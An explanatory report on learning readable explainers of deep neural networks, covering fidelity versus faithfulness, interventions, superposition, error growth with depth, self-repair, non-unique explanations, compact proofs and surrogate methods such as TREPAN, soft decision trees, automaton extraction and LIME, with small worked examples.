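# Learning to represent how a deep neural network reaches its outputs

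## What it means to represent a network's reasoning

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the layout of the steps, but training sets the numbers used in them through many small corrections on example data. The trained network may be very accurate, but even its developers can't tell from the numbers why it gave a particular answer. Some researchers address this by training a second, more readable object to represent the network's computation, such as a decision tree, a list of features, a diagram of causes, or a paragraph of text. The network under study is called the target model, and the readable object learned from it is called the explainer.

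A network can make accurate predictions for bad reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes networks that beat traditional methods at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them sooner and more closely, even though they were at higher risk. If a network learned this pattern and a hospital used the network to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would be in danger.

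AI safety researchers had this aim on their agenda by 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote for a conference, lists "Interpretability of Blackboxes" and "Causal Accounting" under monitoring. Mallah describes reports on how a different input would have changed a black box's decision, or which input features mattered most, and grants that these give an operator only a coarse understanding. For deeper explanations, he suggests training a system to produce a report along with its answer. On causal accounting, he observes that automated explanations often report correlations, and that methods for separating correlation from causation could make them clearer.

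### From input to output

A network arranges its numbers in layers. The input fills the first layer, for instance with one number per pixel. Each unit in the next layer, called a neuron, multiplies every number in the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a non-linear function, each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, no matter how many layers the network had.

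Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, p and q, each between 0 and 1, and all its biases are zero. With their weights, the three neurons of the first hidden layer compute

A = ReLU(4p + q), B = ReLU(−2q), C = ReLU(−p + q),

and the three neurons of the next layer compute

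D = ReLU(2A − 7B + C), E = ReLU(3A + 6B − 5C), F = ReLU(−A + 4B + 9C).

For the input p = 0, q = 1, the first hidden layer holds (1, 0, 1) and the next holds (3, 0, 8). The output layer then computes another set of weighted sums, and the largest sum determines the label. The numbers a layer holds while the network processes an input are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

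No part of a network with millions or trillions of weights needs an explainer. ResNet, an image classifier, has about 50 million weights and biases and performs about 10 billion operations per image (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, *Explaining Explanations*, 2018). The language model in Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion weights and biases and uses 104 billion of them at a time.

Language models mostly use a layout named the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table supplies a list of numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe everything after that as additions to a running total, the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. If x₀ is the embedding and δᵢ is the output of layer i, then after n layers the stream at that position holds

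xₙ = x₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ.

The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary network like the one worked through above, transforms the stream at each position separately. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back to it. At the end, an unembedding step converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

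An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream xⱼ at every position j by a matrix, giving a value vector vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. To update position i, it computes a weighted sum rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where the weights Aᵢⱼ depend on how well the contents of the two positions match. It then multiplies rᵢ by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at i. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could predict the next token only from the present one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Attention lets the transformer use earlier tokens as well.

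The plain sum lets a researcher split a final score into contributions from separate layers, but some current models no longer use it. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes two alternatives: attention residuals, which combine the outputs of earlier layers with weights that depend on the content, and hyper-connections, which carry several streams in parallel. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 uses attention residuals and DeepSeek V4 uses a form of hyper-connections. Methods that assume a plain sum need adapting before they apply to such models.

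### Processing and representation

Gilpin and colleagues distinguish explanations of a network's processing, which describe why a particular input led to a particular output, from explanations of its representation, which describe what information the network contains. They compare the first to a program's execution trace, the record of which steps ran, and the second to a description of the program's internal data structures.

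Representations are in one respect easier to study than individual operations, because ResNet performs billions of operations but has only about 100 layers, and a researcher can examine the activations at any one of them. Researchers may study a whole layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Directions matter because a layer can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Gilpin and colleagues cite a network trained to classify everyday objects in which one internal layer contained enough information for a simple classifier to distinguish bird species.

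That finding establishes only that the layer contained the information. The network's answer may not have depended on it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a property in activations, because a probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network doesn't use. An account of a network's reasoning must therefore cover both what the activations contain and whether and how later steps use it.

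### The shared recipe

The methods for learning an explainer look very unlike one another, but they share a plan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces it to three choices: the questions about the target model that the explainer should answer, the class of explainers to allow, and a measure of the discrepancy between the explainer's answers and the target's. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) adds a limit on size and puts the goal in one line, which in simplified notation reads:

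choose the g in G that minimises mismatch(g, target) + λ · size(g).

Here G is the class of readable explainers, such as all decision trees over a given set of inputs. The mismatch term is the training loss. Size might be the number of branches in a tree, rules in a list or active concepts, and λ sets how much extra mismatch the researcher will accept for a smaller explainer. The explainer also needs to be tested on something that the training did not reward, which the formula does not include.

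Without the size limit, a perfect explainer would be trivial to produce. Gilpin and colleagues note that a printout of every weight and operation describes the network completely, but such a printout helps nobody understand it. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making one of the two superfluous. So every useful explainer leaves something out. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a method across the full range of explanations, from the most readable to the most complete. They consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description if those people cannot understand its limits.

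Several explainers in G may fit the same data equally well while describing different mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a method should then return all of them rather than an arbitrary one. In practice, a training run normally produces one explainer, and a reader who sees only that one cannot tell how many others fit the data equally well.

### Matching outputs and matching activations

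Fidelity is how often or how closely an explainer reproduces the target model's outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) calculates it like accuracy, but with the target's predictions in place of the true answers, so a high-fidelity explainer also reproduces the target's mistakes. If an explainer gives the target's answer on 940 of 1,000 inputs, its fidelity is 0.94.

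An explainer of representation has no outputs to copy. Its task is often to rebuild an activation from a simpler description, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, whose explainer is a piece of text, define it as

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations).

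The variance is the mean squared distance between the activations and their average. If the variance is 10 and the mean squared distance between the rebuilt activations and the originals is 3, then FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. Guessing the average activation every time gives an FVE of 0, because the error equals the variance, and a reconstruction worse than that guess has a negative FVE.

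FVE weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may differ from how much that direction affects the network's output. An FVE of 0.7 therefore does not necessarily mean that an explanation captures 70% of the meaning. If the direction that determines an answer accounts for 1% of the variance, an explainer can miss it entirely and still score 0.99.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

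A test set has 100 photographs of cows and camels. In 99 of them, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, and the last one shows a cow on a beach. The target model answers "cow" when it detects grass and "camel" when it detects sand. An explainer trained to imitate it has learned to use the animal's shape instead. The two agree on every photograph except the beach cow, so the explainer's fidelity is 0.99, but it misrepresents how the target reached its output on all 100. If someone edits the photographs so that each animal stands on the other kind of ground, the two agree on only one.

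The explainer lacks faithfulness, the extent to which it describes the steps the target model takes. Rudin gives a higher-stakes example involving COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS's scores and inferred from it which features COMPAS relies on. Rudin rejects this inference because criminal history and age correlate with race in the datasets Rudin examined, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores of a program that uses age and criminal history.

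More varied test pictures would have exposed the cow classifier. But two systems can agree on every possible input and still work differently. One program can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them in turn, while another computes n(n + 1)/2, and their answers will always match. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a scientific model can perfectly reproduce the inputs and outputs of a natural phenomenon through a different structure. The same argument applies to an explainer, which can match its target's outputs without computing them the same way.

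In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Their example is a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions from explanations that people wrote. The generator learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training ties the text to the model's computation. For the pneumonia network, it might cite age and blood pressure, as a doctor would, and never mention asthma. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where faithfulness has legal consequences. Human ratings cannot catch this problem because, as Ambsdorf (2022) points out in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, they measure persuasiveness.

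Researchers use "faithfulness" inconsistently. Gilpin and colleagues use it for what this report calls fidelity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which is also closer to fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight working definitions and traces their disagreements partly to the concept itself, which leaves substantive choices open. No one can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it. All the available tests are proxies with their own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses, so a "faithfulness" score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

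### Interventions

The most direct of these tests is an intervention, which changes something inside the target model. A researcher may set a neuron to zero, or "patch" it by overwriting its value with the one it had on a different input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) distinguishes correlational evidence, which shows that an internal quantity rises and falls with some property, from causal evidence, which shows that changing only that quantity changes the output as the explanation predicts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the network as a chain of equations, one per layer. An intervention replaces one equation or value, and the rest of the chain runs as usual.

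In the small network above, with p = 0 and q = 1, suppose an explainer identifies C as the cause of F's high activation and predicts that F will fall to zero without it. Setting C to zero changes the first hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0) and the next from (3, 0, 8) to (2, 3, 0). F falls to zero as predicted, but E rises from 0 to 3 because C had been suppressing it. An explainer that left out this effect was right about F but wrong about E.

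The result of an intervention also depends on what the researcher chooses to replace, what they put in its place and which change in the output they measure. *The Weight of Silence* cites a systematic comparison in which such choices altered the conclusion about the same model. A worse problem is that an intervention can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds this for a variety of methods and warns that the artificial state can activate hidden circuits, which then seem to confirm a false explanation.

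In the small network, for example, neuron B is zero for every permitted input because q is never negative, so it plays no part in any answer. Setting B to 5 by hand changes the next layer from (3, 0, 8) to (0, 28, 28). A researcher who looked only at that change would mistake B for one of the most important neurons in the network. Recording B's value on a range of ordinary inputs would reveal the mistake.

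## What makes deep networks hard to summarise

A person can trace the small network above with pencil and paper, but not a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks whether size alone explains the difference. Other writers have attributed the difficulty to five properties of deep networks: they are very large, compute with continuous numbers, apply non-linear functions, have hidden units with no meaning fixed in advance, and are trained on small batches of data in a particular order.

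Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts can't tell by inspecting it why, in general, an input leads to an output. It is training-opaque if they can't tell how the training data produced its parameters. To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a model that people already find transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of if-then questions), and asks whether the result is opaque. Small trees are non-linear and easy to read, so non-linearity alone doesn't make a model opaque. Neither does continuity, because a question about whether someone is taller than a given height is easy to understand. But nobody could follow a tree with a million nested questions, so size is enough for inference-opacity. Training-opacity comes from training on batches of data, because the values of even two parameters may depend on the order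 in which thousands of examples were presented.

One objection is that a person may understand a single ReLU but not a long chain of them. Søgaard replies that the difficulty comes from the chain's length, which is a matter of size. The philosopher Zerilli holds that large linear models stay inspectable in a way that non-linear ones don't. Søgaard's counterexample is a rule that reports "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, which is non-linear but easy to follow. Another objection is that the five properties might cause opacity in combination. Søgaard responds that the literature contains no example of a small model that is inference-opaque, and conjectures that none exists.

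If this is right, the solution is a smaller model that behaves the same way, and Søgaard arrives at the formula from the previous section, mismatch plus a penalty on size. We can't tell from this argument how small the replacement can be. Pruning can remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million still has 50,000. Going much further is difficult because of how networks store and use information.

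### Overlapping features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an explainer cannot simply list the active neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) traced this to superposition, in which a network fits extra features into a layer by overlapping their directions. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

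Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the cost. Place their directions at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. Each feature's readout is the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, only features 1 and 2 remain, at half their true strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that no readout method could distinguish this case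 from one where no features are active.

The arrangement is worthwhile when features are rare. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that the chance of one feature being active grows with its frequency p, while the chance of two independent features being active together grows with p². If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, about 3% of inputs contain at least one of them and about 0.03% contain two or more. The network can therefore store a third feature while misrepresenting about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature.

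An explainer has to find the feature directions without knowing how many there are, as sparse autoencoders attempt to do. How it reads the features also matters. Shi and colleagues analyse an example in which two features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A linear probe can account for at most half the variance of either feature, however rarely the two are active together, whereas a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of it when both are rarely active. A low score on a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a feature is missing.

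It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. A neuron with several meanings also doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, represented by two neurons, that are stored at right angles and then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features don't overlap.

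### Errors that grow with depth

Suppose an explainer describes every layer of a network almost perfectly. The whole description can still be badly wrong, because each layer works on what the previous one produced. Take a network with one number per layer, where every layer computes

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

This doubles any x up to 0.5 and folds larger values back down. The explainer computes the same function but always comes out 0.01 too high. Both start from 0.3:

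| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Explainer | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

If a final value above 0.5 means "yes", the two now give opposite answers.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) states the general worst case as a recursion:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error),

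where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. Here K is 2, so after seven layers the error could be as large as 0.01 × (2⁷ − 1) = 1.27, more than the whole range of values. With K = 0.8 it could never exceed 0.05, no matter how many layers there were. Depth does its damage only when the layers stretch errors faster than they shrink them.

Researchers can measure which of these happens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes two tests of simplified stand-ins for a model's layers. The clean-input test gives each stand-in the original model's activations, and the error-propagating test gives it the earlier stand-ins' output. A perfect copy would score about the same on both. The explainer in the table would be off by 0.01 at every layer in the first test and by 0.51 at the end of the second.

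Results on real models are mixed. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, built stand-ins for the MLP layers of an image classifier that typically captured 89 to 95% of the variance in each layer's output. Classification accuracy clearly fell when the stand-ins replaced every layer at every position in the image, but held up when they replaced only the computation at the special position that summarises the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) got better results with an image generator. With all 32 of its MLPs replaced, the generator still produced the right composition and style, and lost mainly textures, small objects and sharp edges. An explainer of that quality might be good enough to explain why a picture contains a dog, but not to explain details such as the dog's collar.

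Later layers also seem harder to imitate in their own right. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) computed guaranteed upper limits on the gap between layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and their stand-ins, across many rewordings of a sentence at once. The limits grew in later layers, and so did the gaps found by searching for bad cases, so the growth is not only due to loose limits. They examined each layer separately because methods for computing guaranteed limits can't yet handle the full model.

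### Components that compensate for one another

Removing a component can give a misleading result if other components compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this in the language model Chinchilla 7B when it recalls facts. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its contribution and partly made up for the missing layer. An earlier paper had suggested that dropout, which switches off units at random during training, might cause this by training networks to work with parts missing, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout.

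Suppose attention head A adds 4 points to the score of the correct answer, head B adds 2, and everything else adds 4, for a total of 10. If a researcher removes A and B's contribution rises to 5, the score falls only to 9. A method that ranks heads by the effect of removing them would give A an importance of 1, although A supplied 4 of the 10 points in the intact network.

When a head is removed, later components compensate too irregularly for a simple correction. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of a few selected prompts. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, though they sometimes restored more than was lost, and the amount varied greatly between prompts. LayerNorm causes part of this compensation. It rescales the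 residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its output, so if removing a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. A small set of neurons accounts for another part. It is unclear why training produces this compensation, since a model in normal use never loses a head.

Components can also look unnecessary because the test inputs are too easy. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers a transformer with two attention heads and perfect accuracy on a task that involves spotting a repeated token. A researcher who judged the heads by how strongly small changes in each affect the output would prune the weaker one. But that is the head whose attention follows the repeated token when the input shifts slightly, and the model does worse on altered inputs without it.

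### Many explanations for one network

Even with complete access to a network and exhaustive testing, several explanations of how it works may still fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections between neurons. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "p or q, and not both" or "p without q, or q without p". The task was to find out which one the network uses, and where.

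Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies for explaining a network. In the first, a researcher looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then works out what its neurons compute. The team ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that made no errors. For each one, they listed the ways of assigning logic gates to neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all.

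The second strategy starts from an algorithm and searches for neurons that carry its intermediate values. A match counts only if patching in those neurons' values from another input changes the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. A search with only two candidate algorithms found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. The first strategy's counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had a single perfect match, and none had a single circuit interpretation. Nobody could read all 910,000 entries in the list that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a method should return.

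Some of this may be peculiar to toy problems. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer possible explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model performs far more than four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one. They grant that having several explanations may be harmless if each one predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That is enough for a user who wants predictions, but someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs still can't tell. The problem gets worse if the search allows more flexible matches between algorithm and neurons.

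The XOR network also complicates Søgaard's conjecture about small models. Anyone can follow its arithmetic from input to output, so it is probably transparent by Søgaard's definition. But following the arithmetic doesn't reveal which logic gates, if any, the network implements.

### The price of a short explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure the trade-off between brevity and accuracy in explanations of a network. The method turns each explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some value. A good explanation should allow a short proof because it removes the need to check every case. A poor explanation yields a low guarantee because the proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful as possible.

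"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, trained to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They averaged 99.92% accuracy. The networks solve the task in a way people can understand. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower, then copies what it attends to.

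Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each by the arithmetic needed to check it. The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, without using any understanding of how it works. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy. A second proof uses the layout of the network to show that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough to guarantee 95.3% accuracy across all inputs, which takes only about 2²⁵ operations. One of the shortest also uses the account of how attention depends on the size of a number, and guarantees 70.2% with about 2²¹ operations. The networks were just as accurate in every case, so the lower guarantees reflect precision lost in shortening the proofs.

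The guarantee depended on more than the proof's length. Several short proofs treat the head's attention pattern as depending only on the size of the number attended to. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher in those of the 151 networks where this was closer to the truth. So the guarantee partly measures how faithful the explanation is, but it also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one technique for combining worst cases, the 70.2% guarantee dropped to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation. A low guarantee may mean that the explanation is wrong or only that nobody has found a good way to use it in a proof.

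The worst obstacle was a version of the depth problem. Gross and colleagues simplified several of the head's matrices separately, and the resulting errors were small, both individually and combined. But to prove a bound on the combined error, they had to assume that the errors combined in the most damaging way. This made the bound orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice.

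Later work has applied the idea more widely, but that obstacle remains. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to score any explanation of a mechanism on both accuracy and simplicity. The original proofs had to be written by hand for each model and task, whereas *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives a general recipe for deriving one from a learned set of features. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer, but over a complete model the errors add up until the proof guarantees nothing.

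In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) gets guarantees at the scale of GPT-2 by removing the network's normalisation steps, replacing attention heads with short programs, and using an automated solver to check the result on narrow tasks. In two versions of nearly the same task, an explanation with three connections passed for quotation marks, but the circuit extracted for brackets was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads. The guarantees apply to the altered network on a declared set of inputs and don't carry over to the original network.

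## Simpler models fitted to a network's answers

Søgaard proposed remedying opacity with a smaller model that behaves the same way. Researchers have built such models, known as surrogates, since the 1990s. They run the target model on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a readable model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce them. This procedure doesn't depend on how the target stores its features, so superposition and self-repair don't interfere with it. But the training doesn't require the surrogate to follow the target's internal steps.

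### Trees grown from queries

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a trained network. Most tree-growing algorithms learn from a fixed set of examples and their true answers. TREPAN learns from the network's answers instead, and can get more at any time by running the network on new inputs.

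The tree starts as a single node that gives every input the same label, and TREPAN improves it by splitting one node at a time. To choose the node, it gives each one the score

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. Suppose 40% of inputs arrive at one node, where the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time, and 10% arrive at another, where it agrees 60% of the time. The scores are 0.02 and 0.04, so TREPAN splits the second node first, although fewer inputs arrive there.

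Next, TREPAN chooses a question for the node. Ordinary algorithms choose badly far down the tree because few training examples get that far. TREPAN therefore generates new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to the node and labels them with the network. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples for each choice. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, according to how common it is in the training data, so it can generate combinations that never occur, such as a 30-year-old who retired 20 years ago. Part of the tree may then describe how the network treats these unrealistic inputs.

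The questions have the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" For a heart patient, one might be "are at least two of these true: over 60, chest pain, high blood pressure?" An ordinary tree needs five questions to express this. To build a question, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It stops splitting a node when nearly all inputs there very probably get the same answer from the network. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

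TREPAN was tested on networks with at most one hidden layer. C4.5, in the table below, is a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
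| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and on protein-coding DNA they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. On the promoter task, however, the tree agreed with the true answers more often than with the network, which is a fault in a tree meant to explain the network, though it would be welcome in a classifier.

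TREPAN's m-of-n questions make it hard to apply to inputs with many features, according to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), and several later versions convert these into ordinary questions. Images pose a further problem because a question about the brightness of one pixel means little to a reader.

### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, use questions that take in the whole image. Each node has a filter w, with one weight per pixel, and a bias b. For an image x, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

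p = σ(β(x·w + b)),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and a larger β makes the choice more decisive. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible labels. To classify an image, the tree multiplies the branch probabilities along every path and uses the leaf with the highest product. The explanation is the list of filters on the way to that leaf. A reader can view each filter as a picture. One node that had to separate threes from eights, for instance, learned to look for ink in the two places where joining the ends of a 3 would make an 8.

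Because the tree assigns a probability to each branch, Frosst and Hinton could fix its size in advance and train all the filters together by gradient descent. In early attempts, training got stuck with nodes that sent nearly every image down the same branch, so they added a penalty for using the two branches unequally. The penalty weakens further down the tree, where an uneven split may be correct.

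Frosst and Hinton trained a decision tree with eight levels of questions to classify handwritten digits. It reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels, compared with 99.21% for a neural network. When trained on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions, the tree reached 96.76%, about halfway between the two. The network's predictions help because they are probabilities. For an image of a 7 that looks slightly like a 1, they include a small probability for 1, which gives the tree information that the label "7" lacks. On a task of recognising letters from numerical measurements, the same method raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, which closed only about a sixth of the gap to the 95.9% reached by the networks whose predictions it was trained on.

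These figures measure accuracy, but they also limit how high the tree's fidelity can be. On the 10,000 digits of the standard test set, the network must have been right and the tree wrong on at least 245. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree works "in a completely different way" and don't present it as an account of the network. They propose using it in the network's place when someone needs reasons for a decision.

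### Automata from recurrent networks

Trees suit inputs of a fixed size. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each one. The natural surrogate is a finite automaton, which also reads one symbol at a time but has only a few possible states. Each state is marked "accept" or "reject", and a rule determines the next state from the current state and the symbol just read.

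*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts automata with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the target accepts a given word. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton matches the target. If it doesn't, the reply must include a counterexample, which is a word on which the two differ.

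Suppose a network reads words made of the letters a and b and rejects those that contain "bb". L* first queries the empty word, "a" and "b". The network accepts all three, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts every word. The counterexample is "bb". L* now records whether the network accepts each word and whether it accepts that word with another b added to the end.

| Word so far | Verdict | Verdict if b follows | State |
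|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | 1 |
| a | accept | accept | 1 |
| b | accept | reject | 2 |
| ba | accept | accept | 1 |
| bb | reject | reject | 3 |
| bba | reject | reject | 3 |
| bbb | reject | reject | 3 |

Words with the same pair of verdicts share a state. State 1 means that the last letter wasn't b, state 2 means that it was, and state 3 means that "bb" has already appeared. The table also gives the rules for moving between states. From state 2, for example, an a leads back to state 1 and a b leads to state 3. L* proposes this automaton, finds no counterexample, and stops.

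Membership queries only require running the network. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many words to compare. Weiss and colleagues construct a second, rough automaton by dividing the network's possible states into regions and treating each region as one state. They begin with a single region and step through both automata together. When the two give different answers for a word, they run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the word is a counterexample, and if the rough one is wrong, they split a region and start again. The search ends when the two automata agree, though this doesn't prove that either matches the network.

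In 36 of 54 experiments with simple, randomly generated languages, the method recovered exactly the language on which the network had trained. It also found errors that ordinary testing missed. One network classified email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the search soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. Yet Weiss and colleagues never obtained a usable automaton for this network. Their best one had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set. They suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

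### One input at a time

A simple model that can't imitate a network everywhere may still do so near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use this idea in LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain the classification of a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the target on each altered text, and fits a weighted sum of the remaining words to the results. For images, it greys out patches instead. The fit minimises

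Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the target's output on the altered text z, g(z) is the surrogate's, and π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original. A limit on the number of words with non-zero weights keeps the explanation short.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned from a coincidence in the data. Because LIME deletes words and runs the classifier again, it provides better evidence about which words matter than a correlation would, but it doesn't show the steps between the words and the answer.

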